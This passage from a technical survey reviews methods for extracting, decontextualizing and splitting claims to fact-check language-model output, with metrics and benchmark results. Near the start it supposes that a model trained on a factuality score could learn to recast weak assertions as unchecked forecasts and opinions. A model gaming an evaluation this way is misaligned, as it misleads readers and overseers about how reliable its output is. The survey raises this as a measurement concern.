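People also find this distinction hard to make. In the first practice round, the three annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.72. Some cases depend on context. For example, the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources" may describe what a company has done or recommend what companies should do.

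Even a perfect filter leaves out statements that readers care about. Suppose the tarvolin summary had ended: "Tarvolin probably protects the kidneys, and it will replace most older drugs within five years. It is the best option for elderly patients." These sentences contain a hedged claim, a forecast and an opinion, and a doctor might act on them more readily than on the number of patients. If an extractor drops all three, the summary's score doesn't cover its most consequential advice. A model trained on the score could also learn to rephrase its weakest assertions as forecasts and opinions, which nobody checks.

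If the extractor drops only the hedge, the claim becomes "Tarvolin protects the kidneys", which is stronger than what the summary said, so a verifier might reject it even though "probably" was justified. If the hedge stays, the verifier has to judge whether the evidence makes the claim probable, which is harder than looking up a fact. The verifier can at least check the reasons behind a forecast, such as current sales or trial results, but only if the extractor keeps them with the forecast.

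### Measuring the quality of an extraction

Since a score can reflect the extractor as much as the text, several researchers have proposed ways to test extraction separately. The most basic test is fidelity, or whether the claims follow from the text. Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o judge this, and it found that the text supported 99% of the claims extracted by Claimify and by VeriScore, 97% of those from SAFE and 89% of those from DnD. GPT-4o agreed with the two researchers' own labels on 75 of 80 claims.

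An extractor can pass that test by producing very little, so its coverage must also be tested. Metropolitansky and Larson break each sentence into elements and check which of them appear in the claims. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the 50 stars and the 13 stripes, and one matter of opinion, that the flag is iconic. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly treats the sentence as checkable but omits both numbers.

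By this measure, VeriScore covered 56% of the verifiable elements and Claimify 88%. Much of Claimify's performance comes from its selection step. Its F1 score, averaged over verifiable and unverifiable elements, was 83.7%. The score fell to 74.7% when the step only rejected sentences and didn't rewrite mixed ones, and to 54.4% without the step.

*DecMetrics* adds a test for redundancy. Huang scores correctness as the share of claims that follow from the original text, and completeness as the probability that all the claims together support the original. For redundancy, a model groups claims that imply one another into clusters. If P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C,

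semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

A text with four unrelated claims has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If three of the four claims paraphrase one another, the entropy falls to 0.56. If the extractor returns the text unsplit, the entropy is zero.

High entropy is good only if the other two scores are also high. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had by far the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, 2.62, but only 11% of its claims were correct. It produced many different claims that weren't in the text. Huang's own 0.78-billion-parameter model, trained with the three measures as a reward, reached 99% correctness and 94% completeness with an entropy of 0.28. The low entropy is partly due to the test texts, which contain only about 1.5 claims on average.

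The model that computes these measures was 99% accurate on test data made the same way as its training data. On two standard entailment datasets, it was only 83% and 72% accurate, while the best existing model reached about 95% and 94%. The measures may therefore be less reliable on text unlike the model's training data.

*CREDENCE* combines similar tests with a repair step. It checks claims for fidelity, uses a grammatical test for atomicity, and checks whether every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one claim. It treats two claims as duplicates if their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, have a similarity of at least 0.92. When a claim fails, rules split it, restore what is missing or delete the duplicate. If a claim still fails, the language model gets one attempt to correct its own output.

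On a benchmark of social-media-style sentences, the full procedure reduced the share of non-atomic claims produced by Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 8.7% to 2.2%. But Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they built that benchmark with the same splitting logic as their repair rules. On sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the share fell only from 6.6% to 5.3%, and the rules alone made no difference.

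The check for missing names, dates and numbers found more omissions in news text, where Qwen3-8B lost about 17% of these details. The full procedure reduced the loss to about 12%. Leaving out a date can turn a false claim into a true one, so such omissions matter more for verification than clumsy splits.

Repair can also increase the share of non-atomic claims, as about 4% of the model's attempts to correct itself did on the social-media benchmark. In one case, the model had correctly separated a vaccine's effect from the number of volunteers in the trial, then joined them again with "which was tested on 3,200 volunteers". The duplicate test can lose information by deleting one of two distinct claims, such as "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution", which can have a similarity of about 0.94. Tran and colleagues found such cases to be rare.

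Fidelity is the hardest of these properties to measure by similarity. *CREDENCE* compares the embeddings of the extracted claims with those of a reference list and reports an F1 score. A tool that only splits text into sentences scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for Qwen3-8B, even though more than half of the tool's claims were not atomic. When five people compared pairs of extractions, the score matched the majority's choice in 45 of 82 pairs, compared with 34 for an older measure based on shared words. The difference was not statistically significant.

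## Making a claim stand alone

After an extractor splits a text, the verifier usually sees each claim without the sentences around it, so it may not be clear what the claim is about. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for piece-by-piece checking, gives the example "Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati. The school's nickname is Bearcats." The second sentence is short enough to be an atomic claim, but by itself it doesn't identify the school. Several American colleges call their teams the Bearcats, so the verifier could support the claim with a page about the wrong one.

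### What the rewriting involves

Decontextualization puts the missing information back. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task for whole sentences. Given a sentence s and the text c that comes before it, a rewrite s′ is valid if

1. a reader can interpret s′ without any context, and
2. s′ without context has the same truth conditions as s in context c.

Suppose a passage about Croatia's football team says that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. The rewrite replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". If the original sentence answers someone who asked whether Croatia has ever won the tournament, it also implies "no". The definition covers only what a sentence states, so a valid rewrite can lose that implication.

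Choi and colleagues' annotators used six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or description | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking phrase | "For instance" disappears |
| Add a modifier to a phrase | "all fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Add a setting for the whole sentence | A film's prize gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
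| Add background (optional) | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" |

About 30% of the sampled Wikipedia sentences needed no edits to stand alone, over 60% needed some, and for about 10% small edits were not enough. One sentence in the last group begins "The metals' ratios are even greater", which makes sense only after an explanation of how much heat it takes to melt ice. The sample favoured easy sentences. News, fiction, social media posts and technical articles were all harder.

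Fact-checking needs some information that these edits don't supply. Choi and colleagues assume that the rewrite keeps the original's time and place of writing, so "thus far" can stay, but a verifier working years later needs a date. Linking words can also carry information. "For instance" is safe to cut, but cutting "therefore" loses the claim that one statement is a reason for another, just as losing "then" hid the order of events in the tarvolin summary.

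Conditions are also easy to lose. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a forecast that net sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 matches growth in 2023. An extractor that returns "The growth rate of 2024 is the same as in 2023" has turned the condition into a claim.

Researchers differ on whether to restore attribution (who said or believed something). *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) favors rewrites that stay close to the original and lists attribution among the relations that may not make a sentence clearer. That is reasonable for readability, but verifying "Keller said that tarvolin is safe" requires different evidence from verifying "Tarvolin is safe".

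Magomere and colleagues therefore have their model identify attribution, cause, time, negation and similar relations before it splits a sentence into claims, so that the claims preserve them. To resolve references, the model can use only the user's question and two sentences on either side. If these don't settle the meaning, it labels the sentence as one it cannot decontextualize. This discourages guessing, but it will leave some sentences unresolved. In Choi and colleagues' pilot, annotators needed the full document for 10% to 20% of examples.

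### Too little context and too much

Gunjal and Durrett describe a trade-off in how much context to add to a claim. In their example about a medallist at the European Athletics Championships, replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because evidence about another Ann Jansson could support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies her. Adding her date of birth and club makes the claim harder to verify, since few pages that mention a medal will also give those details. If the date is wrong, the verifier will reject the whole claim, and the reader won't know whether the medal or the date was wrong.

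They call a claim a *molecular fact* if it meets two criteria. *Decontextuality* is essentially Choi and colleagues' definition. *Minimality* means choosing, from the set M of rewrites that meet the first criterion, the one that the most documents support:

m* = the m in M with the largest |E(m)|

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. By this rule, "rugby player" is a better way to identify a man called Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more pages will confirm it. The rule describes a goal, since nobody can count all the supporting documents. It also can't choose between rewrites of a false claim, which no reliable document should support.

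Gunjal and Durrett prompt GPT-4 Turbo twice. They use the first prompt to determine whether the name in a claim is ambiguous and, if so, what kind of detail would resolve the ambiguity, such as a profession or a birth year. They use the second to add that detail, with the original answer as context.

To find out how often extra context hides the location of an error, the researchers tested two other rewriting methods on ChatGPT answers: a simple prompt and the method from SAFE, an existing fact-checking system. For example, a rewrite of a claim about when a Blackpink album came out might add that the album was a compilation. The researchers generated an article that confirmed the date but not the addition, and looked for cases where the verifier accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite. They then checked these cases by hand and found that the addition had been unnecessary in 1.7%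 of all claims with SAFE's method and 9.6% with the simple prompt. The higher rate would affect about four claims in a biography with 40.

A second experiment tested the opposite risk, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the page about the right person. The last column comes from a separate hand check of 25 claims per method.

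| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims | Average length | Minimal and unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words | not checked |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words | 24% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words | 52% |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words | 16% |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, so the reasons to prefer molecular facts are their minimality and their better results on unsupported claims. The evidence on minimality is limited. Of 25 molecular-fact rewrites, 13 were good, compared with four for the simple prompt. Even with molecular facts, the verifier got most of the unsupported claims wrong.

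### Keeping the small claim as the unit

Wanner and colleagues' DnDScore avoids part of this trade-off by judging the short claim using the longer one as context. Proof modules that state their premises apply a similar idea to reasoning. The researchers tested DnDScore on biographies written by 12 language models. They either generated both versions of each claim with a single prompt or extracted and rewrote the claims in separate steps. The table shows the average share of claims that the verifier marked as true.

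| What the verifier receives | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| Rewritten claims | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Short claims, with the rewrites as context | 51.6% | 46.4% |

With the single prompt, adding context to the short claims changed 17.0% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from false to true. Many short claims had presumably failed because they didn't identify their subject. For example, the verifier marked "She has appeared in several television series" as true only after the context identified "she" as Susan Sarandon. A few verdicts changed from true to false. One was for a claim that "the sitcom" had starred Matthew Perry, which the verifier marked as false once the context named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

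These higher scores do not prove that the verdicts are better, because Wanner and colleagues support the changes with examples rather than human labels. The order of the steps also matters. When they added context to each sentence before splitting it, the score rose to 61.5%, but the extractor then repeated the same background facts for several sentences, such as that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker.

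DnDScore has a clear advantage when the added context is wrong. One short claim, that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career, was true, but the rewrite gave him another wrestler's name. A verifier that judged the rewrite rejected it, whereas DnDScore accepted the short claim. Another rewrite called Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, but the detail still identified the right prince. Added details like these need their own verdict, or nobody will catch the errors in them.

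Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the added details their own verdicts. They represent a claim as a core statement with *qualifiers*, such as a time, place or condition, attached to it. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has a core, the population figure, and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier reads all three together and marks any part that is wrong. The score is

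TriQuaScore = supported parts ÷ all parts

after removing duplicates. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores two thirds instead of zero.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, Liu and colleagues' scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, which keeps the qualifiers inside each claim. When Liu and colleagues scored each of their own claims as a whole, the difference rose to 9.2 points. The gains are modest, and it isn't always clear which part of a claim is wrong. If a claim says France's population was 64.5 million in one year, but that was the figure for another year, either the year or the figure could be the mistake.

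### Whether context would change the verdict

People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context. Mitra and colleagues' two expert annotators had an agreement score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Their automatic evaluator's agreement score with the humans was only 0.05.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that such judgements also miss what matters for fact-checking. They imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find him opposing regulations on AI or healthcare. Only one court fits the claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount, even though that claim looks incomplete.

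They propose that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Their test has three steps:

1. Write C_max, a version of the claim C with as much context as possible. C must follow from C_max. If nothing is missing, the test ends here.
2. Search for evidence separately for C and for C_max.
3. Check whether each version's own evidence supports it. If C has support, also check whether its evidence supports C_max.

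The table shows the seven possible results and how often each occurred for Claimify, their own extraction method, using Google Search.

| C supported | C_max supported | C's evidence supports C_max | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context missing | – | – | Good | 16.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good | 47.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bad | 7.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Good | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | No | Bad | 6.5% |
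| No | Yes | – | Bad | 5.0% |
| No | No | – | Good | 10.8% |

In the third row, the verdicts agree for unrelated reasons. For example, the short claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a page about a building designer called John Miller would support it. In the fourth row, the short claim is the better search query because it retrieves evidence for both versions and the long claim doesn't.

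Before Claimify splits a sentence, it checks for unclear references, such as "next year", and for grammar that can be read in more than one way. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or one field at each. Claimify tries to settle the meaning from the question and the surrounding text, and drops the sentence if it can't. When it extracts the claims, it puts inferred words in square brackets to show that they weren't in the original sentence.

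Claimify had good results for 80.6% of claims with Google and 80.5% with Bing, while the three other methods ranged from 78.2% to 79.3%. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between Claimify and VeriScore on Bing. Claimify leads partly because it had more claims with no missing context, which automatically count as good. Among the remaining claims, its rate with Google was about 77%, compared with 75% to 76% for the others.

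### Opinions without speakers and findings without populations

Suppose the tarvolin summary had included the sentence "Dr Keller believes tarvolin is safe in pregnancy", and an extractor returned "Tarvolin is safe in pregnancy". Restoring the speaker gives a C_max that doesn't entail C, because Keller could be wrong. The test requires that entailment, so it doesn't apply here. If someone ran it anyway and tarvolin was safe in pregnancy, evidence could support both versions, and the claim could pass even though it states Keller's opinion as fact. Metropolitansky and Larson's separate check, whether a claim follows from the original text, should catch this error.

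Claimify dropped an entire sentence that began "According to CNN," praised solar power, and predicted that it could dominate the US electricity grid in as little as ten years. Claimify could not determine whether the prediction came from CNN or the writer, or when the ten years began. Dropping the sentence prevented a false attribution, but it also meant that nobody would check its claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gases.

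Now suppose the trial included only patients over 70, and the extractor shortened its finding to "Tarvolin lowers blood pressure". If this trial is the only evidence, a lenient verifier will accept both the short claim and the full one, so the test will count the short claim as good. A strict verifier will reject the short claim because nobody has tested younger patients, and the difference in verdicts will reveal the missing population. The test can therefore miss an overgeneralization when the verifier makes the same mistake as the extractor. Checking directly for lost qualifiers is safer, and Magomere and colleagues include such a check in the reward that trains their extractor.

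Agreement between two negative verdicts can also mislead. If John Smith's podcast isn't online, the full claim will be unsupported. The short claim may also fail, but because of his views on healthcare. The test counts the matching verdicts as a good result even though the short claim lacks the context that would explain it.

### When rewriting changes what the model said

An extractor may also correct the text it extracts from. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling Sydney the capital of Australia. An extractor might return "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, Australia". The verifier will rightly mark this claim as true, and the original error will go unreported.

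The same thing could happen to the tarvolin summary. A model trained on the trial registry might write "420 patients" in place of 480. The Maria Keller who founded the clinic is a different doctor, and the model might add a detail that identifies her. The rewritten claim would be true, but the summary would still merge two people. Metropolitansky and Larson criticize Gunjal and Durrett's method for relying on the model's own knowledge to resolve such names.

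Rewriting can introduce errors as well as remove them. Liu and colleagues found by inspection that VeriScore sometimes adds context that isn't in the source. In their comparison of extraction methods, Wanner and colleagues warn that invented details can remain even after a filter discards claims that the original sentence doesn't support.

Such changes seem rare but damaging. On 733 complex claims, Mitra and colleagues' evaluator gave two large models fabrication scores of 1.01 and 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 3. But when they used four measures of claim quality to predict whether the final verdict would be right, fabrication had the most weight, ahead of atomicity, sufficiency and coverage.

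As a safeguard, the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* requires the model to copy claims verbatim, so that the verifier judges the answer's own wording. But copying also preserves references such as "she" and "the school", which can be unclear once the claim is separated from the answer.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method for summarizing several documents that keeps both versions. The model returns a rewritten form and an exact quotation for each claim it extracts. Ordinary software then finds the quotation in the document, because models are unreliable at reporting positions. A quotation can appear in the document without supporting the rewritten claim, so the system checks for support separately. With the tarvolin summary, a check like this would compare "420 patients" in the claim with "480 patients" in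 the quotation and expose the silent correction.

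## When splitting helps the verifier and when it hurts

Hu and colleagues point out that early tests disagreed on whether splitting a text into claims makes the overall verdict more accurate. WiCE, which introduced a dataset of Wikipedia claims, found that splitting helped an entailment model. MiniCheck, which introduced a small fact-checking model, tried the same dataset and splitting method with other entailment models and found no consistent benefit. In a third test, on the ChatGPT answers in the FELM dataset, checking claims instead of longer segments made ChatGPT more accurate as a verifier and GPT-4 less accurate.

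### Verdicts with and without splitting

To find out why, Hu and colleagues compared split and unsplit text on four datasets. Two contain single statements averaging about 35 tokens, with 382 from WiCE and 400 political claims from ClaimDecomp, which draws on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The other two contain whole answers, with 184 by ChatGPT from FELM (averaging 67 tokens) and 396 by Bing Chat (averaging 352 tokens). Each text has one correct label, supported or unsupported.

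GPT-4o-mini split the texts using the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The verifiers were AlignScore (an entailment model from 2023), the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini verifier used a prompt designed for Google results, so it could not be used on the WiCE dataset. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE prompt | FActScore |
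|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 58.1% |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
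| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| Bing Chat | AlignScore | 50.2% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Bing Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

Splitting helped AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. But AlignScore was close to guessing on unsplit text and never exceeded 56.9% on split text, so its gains have little practical value. MiniCheck's largest loss was on WiCE, the only dataset where any verifier was reliable on unsplit text. FActScore's prompt, which produces the most claims, gave the worst result in six of the seven pairings with the two stronger verifiers. Results were similar when Llama-3.1-8B did the splitting.

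Splitting also changed how readily the verifiers approved a text. With FActScore's prompt, which produced about 58 claims per Bing Chat answer, the share of supported answers that MiniCheck approved rose from 23% to 87%, while GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 84% to 17%. Both then performed within a point of guessing. Such shifts can make F1 misleading. On FELM, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48% to about 68%, but its balanced accuracy rose by at most two points. Approving every answer would give an F1 of about 70%.

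The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* flagged many more news summaries when it checked them claim by claim. When its small entailment model checked whole summaries, it caught 52% of those with hallucinations, and 83% of its flags were correct. When the model checked single claims, it caught at least 96%, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. The claim-by-claim version also divided the source article into chunks and flagged a summary if any claim looked contradicted, so the effect of splitting the summaries alone isn't clear.

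### Four kinds of bad split

Hu and colleagues then inspected texts that a verifier had judged correctly when whole but incorrectly when split. They found four kinds of error in the splits.

| Error | Original text | What the splitter returned |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | The cancellations and deportations, without the reason |
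| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | Claims about "the bacterium", which don't say which one |
| Over-decomposition | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean | Three claims, each with one continent surrounding the ocean |
| Alteration | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund | Four claims that they did not |

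Splitting can hide an error by altering what the output said. This happens in the earlier example about Sydney, because all four denials about Marcos and Rizal are true. Splitting can also hide an error by leaving something out, for example if the visa figures are right but the reason is invented.

GPT-4o then looked for these errors in a larger set of splits, and human reviewers agreed with it on 83 of 100. FActScore's prompt more often split too finely. VeriScore's more often left something out, as expected, since it keeps only verifiable claims. Statements that were already short were especially likely to become ambiguous when split.

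Having a model review each split for the four errors and rewrite the bad ones repaired much of the damage. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's prompt and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. The repaired versions of both methods beat the unsplit text by 0.1 to 3.0 points on all three datasets tested. The reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so some of this gain may come from splitting less often.

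### Simpler claims, more noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to judge, but each split can introduce an error, and each extra claim needs another search that may return misleading evidence. In simplified notation,

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(piece) × (1 − E)

where A is the verifier's accuracy on text of that complexity, e is the chance that a single search misleads it, and E combines the noise from splitting with the noise from all the searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak verifier that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on pieces improves from 57% to 68%. A strong verifier, with 85% on whole texts and 90% on pieces, drops from about 81% to 77%.

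The researchers didn't measure e or E in these experiments, so a developer can't use the formula to decide whether to split a given text. But the formula implies that longer texts should gain more from splitting, since they are harder to judge whole. The researchers tested this in three ways.

First, they lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that came before them in Wikipedia. Splitting had lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 3 to 9 points on the original claims, but raised it by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the longer ones. This is weak support because the longer texts kept the labels of the original claims, although the added sentences could contain unsupported statements, and because MiniCheck's accuracy on the longer texts was only 55.5% without splitting.

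Second, they cut the FELM answers into short claims. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points when they split those claims further, whereas splitting the full answers had raised it with two of the three prompts.

The third test varied both text length and the number of pieces. The researchers combined single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. The table shows F1 scores for some of the lengths.

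| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | Best result | Split into nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 (unsplit) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 (three pieces) | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four pieces) | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 (three pieces) | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six pieces) | 0.62 |

Splitting a five-sentence text into three or four pieces raised the score by 11 points, but splitting it into nine erased most of that gain. At every text length, the verifier could reach its best score with no more pieces than the text had sentences, so the best piece for an overall verdict was usually about a sentence long or longer. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking claims worked better than checking sentences, but they scored their detectors on the verdict for each unit, not for the whole text.

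### Stronger verifiers

If strong verifiers gain little from splitting, then splitting should become less useful as models improve. Consistent with this, the better-trained entailment model in *SummaC* hardly benefited from smaller pieces. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) reports contrary results. It compares prompts that ask directly for a verdict with eight existing methods that break a claim into parts, usually by asking questions about it.

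With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a direct prompt averaged 83.7% balanced accuracy on nine benchmarks, while the splitting methods averaged between 75.2% and 81.9%. A direct prompt also did best with the 3-billion-parameter version. With the larger models, the best existing method was a splitting method, scoring 85.5% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 86.5% with the 32-billion version and 86.8% with GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison across sizes lists only the best method for each model, so it isn't clear how far behind the direct prompts were. Splitting also had more chances to come first, because there were eight splitting methods and only two direct prompts.

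One likely reason for the disagreement is that Hu and colleagues kept the splitter fixed and changed the verifier, while in the prompted methods that Roy Dipta and colleagues tested, the same model generally writes the questions, answers them and gives the verdict. In those methods, a stronger model also makes better splits. Roy Dipta and colleagues' benchmarks also supply the evidence with each claim, which removes the noise from repeated searches.

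This evidence comes from models well behind the frontier of late 2026. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025. A current frontier model might judge a whole paragraph so well that splitting only adds noise, or it might split the paragraph so cleanly that little noise is left. The texts are also short, with even the Bing Chat answers averaging less than a page, so the results are weak evidence of how a strong verifier would handle a forty-page report.

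### Giving each claim its own evidence

The quality of the evidence can matter far more than the unit of verification. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, no verifier using Google results scored above 59.5% on unsplit ClaimDecomp claims. With evidence supplied, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 94.9% on the same benchmark. The two tests differed in other ways, including the model, but the gap between the scores is much larger than any effect of splitting in either test.

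Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting a claim fails when every sub-claim comes with the same undivided evidence. They split 399 complex Twitter rumours from five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

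Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. After each sub-claim, the prompt either repeated all the evidence or gave only the sentences that annotators had marked for that sub-claim. Some prompts also included a label for each sub-claim, either assigned by the annotators or predicted by a model. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

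| Labels on the sub-claims | Same evidence repeated | Own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

Unsplit rumours, with all their evidence, scored 0.564. Splitting them with matched evidence and the annotators' labels raised the score to 0.627, a statistically significant gain. The gain with repeated evidence was not significant. On MMM-Fact, a dataset covering many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence and no labels lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The same method made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

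But the annotators' labels reveal most of the answer, and a working verifier has to produce them itself. Without any labels, matched evidence did worse than not splitting. With Qwen's own labels, it scored 0.032 above the unsplit result, but the standard deviation of that score across runs was 0.036. People also chose the matching sentences, which an automatic system would have to find. So the experiment shows that matched evidence can help when the sub-claim verdicts are reliable, and that repeated evidence is risky when they aren't.

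Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a verifier does less damage by abstaining than by being confidently wrong. Suppose the evidence on tarvolin never mentions the dose. If the verifier marks the claim about the dose "unverified", the final judge can rely on the other claims, but if it marks the claim "false", the judge may reject a correct summary.

The graph neural network, which links tweets to news articles, was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims (macro-F1 of 0.458 against 0.569), yet the final verdicts were almost equally good with either model's labels. The network labelled 35% of sub-claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, and caught 4% of the false ones. Qwen caught 31% of the false ones, but it called 24% of all sub-claims false when only about 9% were.

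The network abstained more often than Qwen, which may explain why its weaker labels did so little extra harm. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models differ in many other ways and the network's final scores with matched evidence varied widely between runs. With that evidence, the network's labels still led to a slightly lower average score than Qwen's, so abstaining more often did not produce better verdicts.

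### Fitting the claims to the verifier

If each verifier copes best with claims of a certain size, a splitter could learn to produce them. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size by the number of facts in a claim:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

Atomicity rises with the number of facts in a claim, so a higher value means a less atomic claim. A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. A partly trivial piece, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection, has −1.

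One study merged facts into increasingly large claims and measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the absolute difference between its probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident at an atomicity of 0, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama at 1, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model at 2. T5's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes, so its peak at 2 means little.

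*Dynamic decomposition* trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two. The reward for splitting is the verifier's average confidence in the halves minus its confidence in the original claim. If the verifier's confidence is 0.5 for a claim and 0.7 and 0.6 for its halves, the reward is 0.15. Splitting continues until the network leaves every remaining claim whole. The method needs no labels for the pieces because the reward depends only on confidence, which correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) in the initial tests.

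The link between the verifier's confidence and its accuracy weakened when dynamic decomposition was trained to increase confidence. On PerplexityAI claims containing two or four facts, dynamic decomposition was on average 0.12 more accurate (on a scale from 0 to 1) than four existing splitting methods. On ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, it produced the highest confidence, 0.644, but its accuracy was only 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the other methods. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of claims to the ChatGPT claims being too hard for the verifier. The reward makes the problem worse because it increases with the verifier's certainty, even when the verdict is wrong.

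Magomere and colleagues use the correct label in the reward instead. Their splitter, based on Llama-3.1-8B, first learns from examples written by a much larger Llama model. It then receives rewards for correct formatting, for meeting a checklist of claim quality, and for helping the verifier:

verifier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported, and y is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. The splitter loses most of the reward when its split leads the verifier to a confident mistake. For an unsupported sentence, p = 0.9 earns only 0.19, while p = 0.2 earns 0.96.

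The table shows averages over six test settings, which include FELM and Bing Chat.

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |

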